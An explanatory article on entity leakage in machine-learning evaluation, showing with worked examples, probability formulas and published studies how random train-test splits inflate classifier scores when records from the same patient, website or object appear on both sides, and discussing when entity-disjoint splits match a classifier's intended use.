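# Entity leakage between training and test data: how classifiers score well by recognising what they have seen, and how to test for it

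## What entity leakage is

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "phishing" or "legitimate" to a web page, or "healthy" or "ill" to a recording of someone walking. A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from labelled examples, called training data, and developers then check how often it is right on further labelled examples, called test data. Entity leakage is a flaw in this test that occurs when examples from the same entity, such as a website or a patient, appear in both the training and test data, although developers intend the classifier for new entities. The classifier can then score well by recognising the website or patient, so the score is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

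The training set contains the examples the algorithm learns from, and the test set contains the examples the developers keep back. With a single split, the score can be too high or too low by chance, so many researchers use cross-validation. They divide the data into k parts, called folds, and train k times, each time leaving out a different fold and testing on it. They then average the k scores.

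The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that get the right label. It overstates a classifier's ability when one class is rare, since a program that labels every page legitimate is 99% accurate if one page in a hundred is phishing. Many researchers therefore report macro-F1 or AUC. The F1 score of a class is 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of examples assigned to the class that belong to it, and R (recall) is the share of the class's examples that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the classifier's threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

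A record is one labelled example, such as a web page, a photograph or a few seconds of sensor data. An entity is what several records come from or describe, such as a patient, a publisher or a web domain (a website's registered name). A random split assigns individual records to training or test at random, regardless of entity. An entity-disjoint split assigns whole entities, so no entity appears in both training and test data. Medical researchers often call these "record-wise" and "subject-wise" splits, and statisticians call entity-disjoint splits "grouped". The split gap is the score under a random split minus the score under an entity-disjoint split.

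Splitting records at random usually puts some of the same people in both the training and test sets. If every person has ten records and each record has a one in five chance of landing in the test set, about 89% of the people will appear in both.

### Four walkers

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) illustrate the consequence in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* with four imaginary people and one measurement, walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records, and their speed is the same in all ten.

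Under a random split, a test record at 0.4 m/s has up to nine other records at that speed in the training set, all labelled "healthy". The classifier can reach 100% accuracy by memorising the label for each of the four speeds, without using any information about how Parkinson's disease affects gait.

When whole people are held out, a sensible classifier would use the general rule that slow walking points to disease. With a cut-off at 0.5 m/s, that rule classifies the fast healthy person and the slow patient correctly but gets the other two wrong, because the slow healthy person walks more slowly than the fast patient. Saeb and colleagues put the accuracy at roughly 50%. An algorithm that copies the label of the nearest known speed would get all four people wrong when each is held out, because the person closest in speed to each one has the opposite health status. The same algorithm scores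 100% under the random split.

The entity can also be a web domain instead of a person. A phishing page imitates the page of a bank or a shop in order to steal passwords. Suppose a researcher collects ten pages from each of four web domains and counts the links on every page. Every page has 100 links on a legitimate shop's site, 40 on a legitimate dental practice's site, 60 on one phishing site and 20 on another. As in the walkers example, a classifier trained on some of these pages can learn that 40 links means legitimate, which is correct for the dental practice's remaining pages but doesn't help to classify a new website. Real sites are even easier to recognise, because their pages usually share a template and a footer.

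The relevant entity may also be unrecorded. Criminals often build phishing sites from kits, ready-made packages that contain a complete site, so pages on unrelated web domains can come from the same kit. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), who compiled *PhreshPhish*, a collection of some 617,000 phishing and legitimate pages, identify shared kits as a likely source of leakage. They usually could not tell which kit had produced a page, so they dropped test pages that too closely resembled a training page.

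### Two ways to profit from a known entity

In both examples, all records of an entity share one label. The classifier therefore only needs label lookup, which means identifying the entity a record comes from and repeating the label that entity had in training.

Overlap can help a classifier even when an entity's identity gives no hint of the label, as can happen when each entity has records of every class. Saeb and colleagues compared the two splits on smartphone recordings of 30 people performing six activities, including sitting, walking and climbing stairs. Knowing who carried the phone does not reveal the activity. Yet under a random split the error was about 2%, whether the data came from two people or from 30. Under an entity-disjoint split it was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with 30. The random split probably gives a lower error because a classifier with data from a particular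 person can learn what climbing stairs looks like for that person. Such a link between features and label, which holds for one entity but not in general, is an entity-specific pattern.

Entity leakage can also affect phishing detection. *DeltaPhish* (Corona, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) studied legitimate websites that attackers had broken into. Its dataset contains 1,012 phishing pages, each with three to five legitimate pages from the same site, so the web domain alone doesn't determine the label. A classifier trained on some of a site's legitimate pages could still learn that pages with that site's template are legitimate and pages without it are suspect, a rule that works only on that site. Corona and colleagues kept all pages from each domain on the same side of the split between training and test data. Their detector also measures how much a page differs from its own site's homepage,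 a comparison that works on unseen sites too. It is common elsewhere on the web for one domain to host both phishing and legitimate pages. Dalton and colleagues found that the most common domains in phishing addresses are often legitimate hosting services such as Vercel and Blogspot, where anyone can publish.

Label lookup is probably the stronger effect in most data. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) simulated grouped data in which the outcome varied within each group. Random splitting understated the error only slightly with ten groups and hardly at all with 50. The understatement became considerable in many settings when a feature was constant within each group, as family income is within a household. Hornung and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more understatement partly because their labels were constant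 within groups. However, the simulated outcome was a number, not a class, and the smartphone recordings show that entity-specific patterns can matter a good deal when there are few entities with many records each.

### Neighbouring faults

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available. This definition covers much more than shared entities. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists eight types of leakage, and separates shared people or units from duplicates and from illegitimate features.

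Entity leakage is most easily confused with exact duplication, the extreme case in which an entity's records are all identical. Removing duplicates can still leave different records of the same entity in both the training and test sets. For *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) photographed 172 discarded objects many times each, then deleted identical files by comparing their checksums (short fingerprints of a file's content). A random split of the remaining 4,160 images still put 155 of the objects in both the training and test sets. One neural network that they trained from scratch reached a macro-F1 of 98.2% on that split and 79.5% on objects that were not in its training data.

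The same holds for text. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, describe "entity-level data leakage" in a set of questions about scientists that has no duplicate rows but several questions about each person. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) gives separate figures for duplicate items and shared suppliers. On one dataset, a model that sorts purchases into categories scored 43.8% under a random split, 40.4% when the split kept identical items together, and 32.6% on suppliers absent from its training data. The last drop may not be due only to the loss of familiar suppliers, because new suppliers may also sell different things.

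The boundary is less clear when copies are inexact or have new names. *CyberCane* (2026) uses a collection in which each of 3,075 emails exists in four versions, one written by a human and three rewritten by a language model. A checksum would not match these versions, but they are the same message, so the study keeps them together when it splits the data. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) reports the opposite problem. Its training and test sets, which hold formal encodings of problems stated in words, share no problem identifiers, but 298 of the 950 test rows repeat a training problem's text verbatim because the same problems reappeared under new identifiers. The repeats made little difference in this case, with a detection score of 0.961 on all rows and 0.955 on those with new text.

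A feature can also give the label away by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from the patient's use of drugs against high blood pressure. A patient's identification number is harder to classify. Perlich, Melville and colleagues, in *Breast Cancer Identification*, their report on winning the KDD Cup 2008 contest, count the predictive information they found in the patient identifier among the most important parts of their solution. This looks like entity leakage because an identifier names an entity, but the number could also give the label away by itself. Holding out whole patients distinguishes these two explanations. Remembering known patients does not help a classifier with a new one, but if low numbers went mostly to one class of patient, a new patient's low number still indicates the label. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't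 Push the Button!*, classify the case as label leakage. They allow that the number may be legitimate if it merely stands for a region and the developers want the classifier to use the region.

Language models first learn from an enormous body of general text, a stage called pretraining. If that text contains a benchmark's questions and answers, a model can recall them, however the benchmark is split. *IRC-Bench* (2026), which asks models to identify an entity from the clues in a first-person reminiscence, is a borderline case. Its training and test parts share no entities, but a language model may have read about the test entities in pretraining. *IRC-Bench* does not count this as leakage, because knowledge of the entity is the task, and its split protects only the wording of its own examples. That is reasonable for its purpose, but it would not support a claim that a model can identify things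 it has never read about.

Ordinary distribution shift means that new data differ in kind from the old, whether or not any entity recurs. Jahan and colleagues measured the effects of both entity leakage and distribution shift. Networks pretrained on a large general photograph collection lost only 1 to 2 points of macro-F1 when the objects were new. On another team's photographs from Dhaka, accuracy fell a further 15 to 22 points. The objects were new in both tests, so the absence of familiar objects cannot explain the further drop.

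With large entities, the distinction between entity leakage and distribution shift can disappear. Zech and colleagues, whom Kapoor and Narayanan cite, found that pneumonia models trained on one hospital's images did not generalise to another's, because each hospital produces its images slightly differently. A new hospital is therefore both a new entity and a new distribution. Suppose a study uses images from the same several hospitals in both its training and test data. If it claims a result for hospitals in general, its score suffers from entity leakage, but if it claims a result only for those hospitals, a later drop elsewhere is distribution shift.

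### When overlap is harmless

The claim matters just as much for smaller entities. Saeb and colleagues distinguish diagnosing new people from making a prognosis for a known patient. In the second case, a personal model should use the patient's own earlier records, and a split by time is appropriate. For example, a phone that learns its owner's gait to track recovery from a stroke only has to work for that owner. Hornung and colleagues recommend splitting by single record when the classifier will serve groups already in the training data, and by whole group when it will not. Researchers disagree about which case some uses fall under. The 155 shared objects in the waste photographs would do no harm if a machine only had to sort those same 172 objects, but they make the test misleading for a machine that has to sort new rubbish.

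## How much recognising entities can add to a score

Entity leakage raises a score only if test records have siblings (other records of the same entity) in the training data and the classifier gains from them. Simple probability is enough to calculate how common siblings are and, with a few assumptions, how much they can add to the score.

### How often a test record has a sibling in training

Suppose every entity has m records, and each record goes to the test set with probability t, independently of the rest. A test record lacks a sibling in training only if all m − 1 of its siblings also went to the test set, which happens with probability t^(m−1). The chance that it has at least one sibling in training is therefore

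q = 1 − t^(m−1).

With 20% of records in the test set (t = 0.2), the probability q that a test record has a sibling in training is 0.80 when records come in pairs, 0.96 when they come in threes and 0.998 when they come in fives. A smaller test fraction raises q. In ten-fold cross-validation t is 0.1, so a test record from a pair has its sibling in training 90% of the time.

In the earlier example of people with ten records each, about 89% of the people appeared on both sides of the split. That figure understates the problem, because nearly all the others have no test records and so don't affect the score. Only about one test record in two million comes from a person with no records in the training data.

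Real entities differ in size, so q has to be an average over records. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, estimated it for near-identical files in ten collections of source code. With 60% of the files in training, the expected share of test files with a near copy in the training set ranged from 5.7% to 77.8% across the collections. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* counted the overlap directly and found that, under a random split, about 61% of test rows in each of its two datasets repeated the text of a training row, because organisations keep buying the same things.

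### From overlap to score

Accuracy under a random split is an average over two groups of test records:

random-split accuracy = q × (accuracy on seen entities) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on new entities).

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* gives separate accuracies on seen and unseen text for DistilBERT, a small language model trained to assign product codes to purchases by the state of California. On a random split, the model was right on 54.0% of the test rows whose text had appeared in training and on 29.6% of the others. The seen rows made up 58.2% of the test set, so the overall accuracy, which is the weighted average of the two, was 43.8%.

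The 29.6% is lower than the 40.4% that the same model scored when the split kept identical texts together. Texts that are new under a random split are mostly rare ones, which are probably harder to classify. Scoring the model on them is therefore a poor substitute for an entity-disjoint test.

Predicting the accuracy on seen entities takes some assumptions about recognition. Suppose all records of an entity share one label. The classifier recognises a share r of the records from known entities and gives them the right label by lookup. On everything else it falls back on its real skill a, which is its accuracy on new entities. Its accuracy on seen entities is then r + (1 − r)a, and the whole score becomes

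random-split accuracy = a + q·r·(1 − a).

The split gap is q·r·(1 − a), so for a given q·r, recognition adds more to the score when the classifier's true accuracy, a, is lower. The error rate on a random split is (1 − a)(1 − q·r), which is the true error rate multiplied by the share of test records that the classifier cannot look up.

Suppose a researcher has 200 web domains with 20 pages each, puts a random fifth of the pages in the test set, and trains two phishing classifiers on the rest. Both recognise 95% of the pages from known domains. One has a real skill of 0.60, little better than guessing if half the pages are phishing, and the other 0.80. With 20 pages per domain, almost every test page comes from a domain that is also in the training set, so q is practically 1. The weaker classifier therefore scores 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.98, and the stronger one scores 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.99.

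| Accuracy on new web domains | Random split, 20 pages per domain | Random split, 2 pages per domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The random split has cut both error rates by a factor of 20 and reduced the difference between the classifiers from 20 points to one. Chance alone could produce a one-point difference, since its standard error is about 0.006 even if all 800 test pages count as independent. If the weaker classifier recognised 99% of known pages instead of 95%, it would score 0.996, higher than the stronger one.

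With only two pages per domain, q falls to 0.80, and the weaker classifier scores 0.90 and the stronger one 0.95. The gaps are still 30 and 15 points. These figures are probably too high for real pairs, because a single training page gives a classifier less to recognise a domain by. If r dropped to 0.5, the scores would be 0.76 and 0.88.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the recognition rate implied by a measured gap. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, constructed two similar teaching examples. In the first, 30 people contribute 20 brain recordings each, and accuracy is 97.0% under random ten-fold cross-validation and 71.0% on new people, which implies a recognition rate of about 90%. In the second, 200 patients contribute two eye scans each, and accuracy is 95.0% under random cross-validation and 81.5% on new patients, which implies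 a rate of about 81%.

In real comparisons of models, a random split has hidden or reversed differences in performance. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) tested four neural networks on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Under a random split, three of them came close to 100% at detecting Parkinson's disease. When the networks were tested on people absent from the training data, the smallest of the three had a median balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rates for each class) of 85.4%, and another had 53.3%. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, a program that gives each purchase the code of the most similar training text scored 87.5% on Washington State's purchases under a random split, against 87.1% for DistilBERT. When identical texts were kept on the same side of the split, DistilBERT led by 83.0% to 79.5%.

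### What makes the gap grow or vanish

The factor (1 − a) in the formula implies that leakage inflates scores most on hard tasks. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, tested this on brain scans by entering a fifth of the participants twice. Each model's score was the correlation between its predictions and the true values. The duplicates added 0.28 for attention problems, where the correlation without them was 0.01. They added 0.14 for a reasoning test, where it was 0.30, and 0.04 for age, where it was 0.80. The formula is for accuracy, not correlation, but the results follow the same pattern.

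#### How distinctive the entities are

Recognising entities can raise a classifier's score only if the classifier can tell them apart. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, varied how distinguishable recordings were in a simulation of drone radio signals. There were two classes with eight recordings each, and each recording was cut into 50 segments. One of the 20 features contained information about the class, enough for an accuracy of about 0.65 at best on a new recording. The other 19 contained a random fingerprint shared by all segments of a recording. Without any fingerprint, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) scored 0.63 under a random split and 0.62 on new recordings. With a fingerprint four times as strong as the noise, it scored 1.00 under a random split and 0.50 on new recordings, no better than guessing.

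The drop from 0.62 to 0.50 matters because the simple formula assumes that real skill is fixed. Here the fingerprints also obscured the one useful feature during training, so they lowered a while raising r. Shulman predicts a gap of about one minus the best possible accuracy, or 0.35 here. The measured gap was 0.50 because the classifier's accuracy was well below the best possible.

At the other extreme, Rosenblatt and colleagues let members of one family fall on both sides of the split, which raised the correlations by at most 0.02. The effect was small partly because most participants had no relatives in the data. But even in a set of 563 pairs of twins the gain was only 0.02 to 0.04, apparently because a twin's brain scan is too weak a clue to help much.

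#### How many entities there are, and how many records each has

With few entities, a classifier can easily find a rule that sorts them correctly by accident. Shulman quantifies this for linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a flat boundary, using a theorem by Thomas Cover. For N randomly labelled points in general position in p dimensions, the probability that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two labels equals the probability of at most p − 1 heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. With 19 fingerprint features, such a boundary always exists for up to 19 recordings, exists half the time for 38, and almost never exists for 64.

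This limit does not apply to flexible classifiers. With 64 recordings in the simulation, the random forest still scored 0.97 under a random split and 0.54 on new recordings. Adding entities may therefore do little to stop memorisation, but it can still close the gap between the two scores by improving performance on new entities, as it did with the smartphone recordings of Saeb and colleagues.

At three records per entity, q is already 0.96, so further records barely raise it. They can still raise r, because a classifier trained on 50 pages from a web domain has more to recognise the domain by than one trained on two. Hornung and colleagues likewise expect error to be understated more when groups are larger, because the learning algorithm can fit each group better.

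#### Whether labels vary within an entity

If an entity's records carry different labels, recognising the entity does not always give the right label. Let c be the share of recognised records that carry their entity's most common label. Label lookup is then right with probability c instead of 1, and the gap becomes q·r·(c − a), so lookup adds nothing to the score unless c is higher than a. In the web-domain example with c = 0.90, the random-split scores are 0.885 and 0.895.

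The value of c can differ a lot between datasets, as in the purchase data. In the California data, 47.6% of rows have a text that appears elsewhere with a different code. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* calculates that a program that sees only the text can therefore score at most 79.4% at the most detailed level of codes, even if it knows the most common code for every text. For the Washington data, where the text is usually a full product title, the limit is 98.4%.

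Almost every person in the test data can also appear in training without raising the score. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) checked this for a system that transmits images and speech. Its image data has about 20 photographs of each of 10,177 celebrities, so under a random split nearly every test photograph shows someone who is also in the training set. Accuracy was 0.862 both under a random split and on new people. On spoken commands, it was 0.925 under a random split and 0.931 on new speakers. The speech result is easy to explain, since knowing who is speaking doesn't reveal which word they are saying. Patterns specific to each person could still have helped in both cases, but with thousands of people in the data they evidently didn't.

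#### How readily the classifier memorises

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) added duplicate records to some 2,000 datasets and compared six learning algorithms. At 10% duplication, scores rose least for naive Bayes, which keeps only a few summary statistics for each class. Logistic regression had the next smallest rise, and single decision trees had the largest. The difference in inflation between logistic regression and decision trees grew from 0.011 AUC at 5% duplication to 0.064 at 30%. Similarly, when Allamanis enlarged a neural network that predicts the next word of a program, duplicated files inflated its accuracy more.

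Bigger models do not always gain more. In the California purchase data, keeping identical texts together lowered the score of DistilBERT, which has 67 million parameters, by 3.4 points. It lowered the score of the program that copies the most similar text by 8.6 points, although that program learns nothing beyond its stored examples. The gain depends on how directly a method reuses single training records, and parameter count is only a rough guide to that. Subtracting a standard amount therefore cannot correct a published random-split score.

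### Why the number of entities sets the uncertainty

Holding out whole entities removes the inflation, but it also shows how little independent evidence many datasets contain. If a classifier gets one page of a web domain wrong, it will probably get the domain's other pages wrong too, so 20 pages from one domain provide much less evidence than 20 pages from 20 domains.

Score each test record 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call the variance of these scores σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two records from the same entity. The sum of m such scores contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their mean, a formula that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies to human ratings of language models:

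variance of the mean = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Averaging over k independent entities divides this by k. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from survey statistics. It shows how many times larger the variance is than it would be for independent records. Dividing the number of records by it gives the effective sample size:

effective records = k·m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

In the web-domain example, an entity-disjoint split with t = 0.2 holds out 40 domains with 20 pages each. Suppose accuracy is 0.70 and ρ is 0.5. If the classifier gets one page right, it then gets another page from the same domain right 85% of the time, compared with 35% if it gets the first page wrong. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 800 pages give about as much information about accuracy as 76 independent pages. The standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30/76), or about 0.05, and the 95% interval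 runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.80. Treating the pages as independent would give a standard error of 0.016 and an interval of 0.67 to 0.73.

Collecting more pages from the same domains hardly helps. As m grows, the effective number of records approaches k/ρ, which is 80 here, so even 200 pages per domain would add only about three or four. Spreading the original 800 pages over 80 domains would give about 145 effective records.

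Even so, the small test on new domains ranks the two classifiers from the earlier example more reliably. On its 40 domains, their scores differ by 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference is nearly three standard errors. On the random split, they differed by 0.01, which is less than two standard errors even when every page is counted as independent.

Baygin and colleagues take a stricter view, writing that 600 recordings from 30 people remain 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. The formula gives the same number when ρ is 1. When ρ is lower, the recordings count as somewhat more than 30 units, but never more than 30/ρ.

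A correlation of 0.5 is high but realistic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much standard errors grow when related test questions for language models are treated as groups. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. If every passage had the same number of questions, that would imply a ρ of about 0.54. The same calculation gives about 0.28 for a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and about 0.09 for a set of school reading tests. Low correlations still matter when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 records per group and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of records.

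According to the same work, putting an effective sample size into the usual formula for proportions gives only a first approximation. With few entities, the interval becomes unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of computing intervals for grouped questions. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. The interval from 0.60 to 0.80 for 40 web domains is therefore a rough guide.

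Researchers can split their data correctly and still underestimate the uncertainty in their results. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated health studies in which the sensor data had no relation to the diagnosis, and always held out whole participants. A significance test that treated each stretch of sensor data as independent still gave false positives in 70 to 80% of the simulations, against a nominal rate of 5%. Increasing the number of participants from 20 to 80 did not help. Resampling whole participants cut the rate to between 10 and 17%, still two to three times the nominal rate. Alve cites a review of 65 smartphone studies with a median of 52 participants, so many real studies are about the size of those simulated.

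The split gap is also uncertain. Rosenblatt and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 participants from a large brain-scan dataset and measured how splitting families between training and test data changed the results. The change in correlation for the reasoning test ranged from −0.34 to +0.25. With 400 participants, it still ranged from −0.12 to +0.13. A small study that compares the two splits once can therefore miss real leakage or report leakage where there is hardly any.

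## Which split matches the use of the classifier

Whether a random split or an entity-disjoint split gives the right score depends on whether the classifier will be used on new entities or on the ones it trained on. The gap between the two scores does not show which is right. Recent work mostly takes this for granted. Baygin and colleagues call a split correct only relative to the stated use, and Alve assumes an entity-disjoint split from the start. The point was still in dispute in 2017, when Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, who had reviewed a paper by Saeb and colleagues for the journal *GigaScience*, published their disagreements alongside a reply from Saeb and colleagues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*.

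### The argument for imitating the use

Saeb and colleagues assume that a test is valid only if the training and test sets are independent. They add that what counts as independent depends on how the classifier will be used. A classifier that will diagnose new patients should be tested on an entity-disjoint split, yet almost half of the studies they reviewed used a random one.

Saeb and colleagues' first evidence is the experiment with smartphone recordings of 30 people. Each of the 10,299 records describes 2.56 seconds of movement with 561 features. They trained random forests and varied the number of folds and the number of people, which changed how many people a forest learned from under an entity-disjoint split. Under that split, the error fell from 27% with one person in training to 9% with 15 and about 7% with 29, while under a random split it stayed at about 2%.

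This shows that the two splits disagree, but not which one is closer to the truth, because the experiment had no further people to test on. Saeb and colleagues therefore simulated a diagnosis problem in which they could create as many new people as they liked. Each feature value x in a record is a sum of four parts:

x = aβ + bu + cv + dε.

Here β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, so a sets the strength of the disease effect. u, v and ε are random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each person and feature has a new u, so b sets how much people differ from one another. Each record and feature has a new v, so c sets how much one person's records vary. ε is common to everyone. The simulation had 4 to 32 people, half of them patients, each with 100 records of 10 features. Saeb and colleagues fixed a at 0.5 and d at 0.1, and varied b and c between 0 and 2.

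In the extreme case b = 2 and c = 0, all records of a person are identical, so a classifier trained on some of them can be right about the rest every time. For a new person, even the best possible classifier would be wrong about 21% of the time, because differences between people obscure much of the disease effect.

Saeb and colleagues measured the true error by testing every trained classifier on 10 further simulated people. The entity-disjoint estimate was close to the true error and followed it as the number of people changed. The random split gave a far lower estimate, especially when there were few people. With only four people, raising b alone steeply increased the entity-disjoint error but did not increase the random-split error.

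### Little's objections

Little accepts that a flexible classifier can learn to recognise people instead of a disease. His objections concern the explanation and the remedy.

Little argues that records can cluster by person and still be independent and identically distributed, which is all that ordinary cross-validation requires. For example, each record could come from picking a person at random and then drawing a measurement from that person's own distribution. One person's measurements would resemble each other, but each draw would be independent of the others. Under this model, a random split creates no dependence between training and test data. He supports this with speech recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, in which the average correlation between a person's successive records was only 0.06.

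Little also argues that holding out people creates a problem that a random split does not have. If every person has a distinctive range of values, the test data no longer follow the same distribution as the training data. In the speech recordings, one feature differed significantly between each person and the rest. He concludes that an entity-disjoint split cannot consistently estimate the error on such data.

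The split gap may therefore have another explanation. Removing a person from the training data removes every example of that part of the pattern, so the classifier may underfit, failing to learn a relationship it could have learned from the full data. If so, the entity-disjoint error is too high, and the random-split error may be right.

Little also warns that holding out people leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age instead of disease, and it will do so just as well on new people from the same study. Researchers might then trust the result only because the split followed the recommended procedure. He advises trying both splits, treating an unexpected difference as a sign of confounding by identity, and removing the source of the confounding.

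### What each side has to assume

The disagreement about independence comes from different assumptions about what is known. If you know who produced a recording, that person's previous recording may not help you predict it any better. But when the next patient is unknown, two recordings of that patient are strongly related, because a high value in one makes a high value in the other more likely.

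Varoquaux expresses this with a model in which the label depends on the features X and on a confound Z, such as the person's identity. For new patients, the expected error must be averaged over Z (a marginal expectation), so all of a person's data must go on one side of the split. For a known patient's future, the expected error is calculated for a given Z (a conditional expectation), and the person should appear on both sides. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) notes that statisticians make the same distinction for models with group effects.

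Little's model therefore describes a use in which future records come from the same people as the existing ones, not a small study of a large population. If the 10,299 smartphone records were independent draws from a city of a million people, they would come from more than 10,200 people, but they come from only 30. His model could also fit new patients if people came in a few types and the data already covered every type. But then holding out one person would usually reduce performance only slightly, since others of the same type would remain in the training data. A large split gap is therefore evidence that the data don't cover people in this way.

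Low correlation between successive records doesn't make a random split safe either, because, as Little rightly says, the problem can arise without dependence between them. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, v is independent from one record to the next, so Little's check would find no dependence within a person, yet the random split greatly understated the error on new people. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), which introduced permutation tests for this kind of recognition, likewise found that it can arise when a person's records are independent of each other, as long as people differ in the average or spread of their features.

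A held-out person differs from the people in the training data, and a new patient will differ from the study's participants in the same way. The entity-disjoint estimate relies on the assumption that the participants are a random sample of future patients, as Saeb and colleagues do in their reply. If that assumption fails, for example because the study recruited from only one clinic, this estimate can be wrong too.

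They also argue in their reply that, with a random split in a small study, one could absurdly "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from nose length, because nose length identifies the person. They concede that even an entity-disjoint score can be too high when developers repeatedly adjust a classifier after seeing its results on the same held-out people. They recommend isolating the test data from the start or running a preregistered replication.

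Little is right about age, and Varoquaux agrees that changing the split can measure a confound's effect but cannot remove it. For example, older people move more in brain scanners, and movement changes the images, so a program that estimates age from scans might be detecting movement instead. To check for this, Varoquaux and his collaborators tested their program on a subset of people chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. Both reviewers also criticise leaving out one person at a time, because a score from such a small test set is unstable. Varoquaux instead recommends many repeated splits with 10 to 20% of the data in each test set.

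Saeb and colleagues have the better argument when the classifier will be used to diagnose new patients. The remaining objection is underfitting, because comparing two splits also means comparing classifiers trained on different data.

### A formula for the bias

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, formalised the principle that a test should imitate the classifier's use. They proved that cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate if a test fold and its training data have the same joint distribution as future cases and the data used to train the final model. Correlation between records is therefore harmless if the same correlation will exist in use. The estimate can be biased when the training data carry more information about the test labels than they will carry about future labels.

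Their formula for the bias covered squared error, a measure for numerical predictions. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended it to classification. Let y be the true label, 0 or 1, let ŷ be the prediction, and let L(y, ŷ) be the loss, which is the penalty for predicting ŷ when the truth is y. Define

D(ŷ) = L(0, ŷ) − L(1, ŷ),

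which is how much more a prediction costs if the true label is 0 than if it is 1. When the loss just counts errors, D is 1 for a prediction of 1 and −1 for a prediction of 0. The same definition works for cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and for any other two-class loss that is averaged over records. The bias is

w = (1/n) Σ Cov(D(ŷᵢ), yᵢ) − Cov(D(ŷ_new), y_new).

The sum runs over the n records in the dataset. For record i, yᵢ is the label and ŷᵢ is the prediction of a classifier trained on the other folds. For a new record from actual use, y_new is the label and ŷ_new is the prediction of a classifier trained on the same number of records. Cov is the covariance, which measures how closely predictions follow labels. The result w is the true error in use minus the expected cross-validation error, so a positive w means the cross-validation score is too good. The formula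 assumes that each class, and each prediction, is as common in use as in cross-validation.

The weaker phishing classifier from the earlier example was right on 98% of pages under a random split and on 60% of pages from new web domains. If half the pages are phishing and the classifier labels half of all pages as phishing, the covariance equals the accuracy minus 0.5. It is 0.48 in cross-validation and 0.10 on new domains, so w is 0.38 for use on new domains, the same as the split gap. If the same classifier, with the same cross-validation score, is used only on further pages from the 200 domains in its training data, and those pages are like the existing ones, the covariance in use is also 0.48 and w is zero.

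In a simulation in *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026), w grew with the similarity of records in a group. With no group structure, random folds gave an unbiased AUC for new groups. When 39% of the variation in the underlying risk score lay between groups, the AUC was 0.011 too high, and at 62% it was 0.024 too high. Random forests had a larger bias than the two linear methods. These biases are all much smaller than the one in the phishing example, where the classifier can use label lookup.

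#### Correcting the score instead of the split

In principle, one could keep the random split and add an estimate of w to the error. Yuval and Rosset do this by fitting a statistical model with a random effect for each entity, simulating new labels from it, and measuring how closely the predictions of retrained classifiers follow the simulated labels. They use a simpler version of the formula that compares predictions and labels with the features held fixed. For new entities, the second covariance in this version is zero because the training labels contain no information about the new entity's effect.

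The simpler version requires the features of new records to relate to the training features in the same way as the features of the test folds do. This is doubtful when features reveal the entity. For example, a web page shares its template with training pages if its domain is in the training data, but not if the domain is new. Yuval and Rosset leave such differences in features to future research.

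The correction still worked fairly well in a test where features clearly depend on the entity. Yuval and Rosset trained a neural network to detect smiles in about 2,000 photographs of 100 celebrities, and measured its true error on 900 others. Over 200 repetitions, the correction removed most of the bias of random cross-validation.

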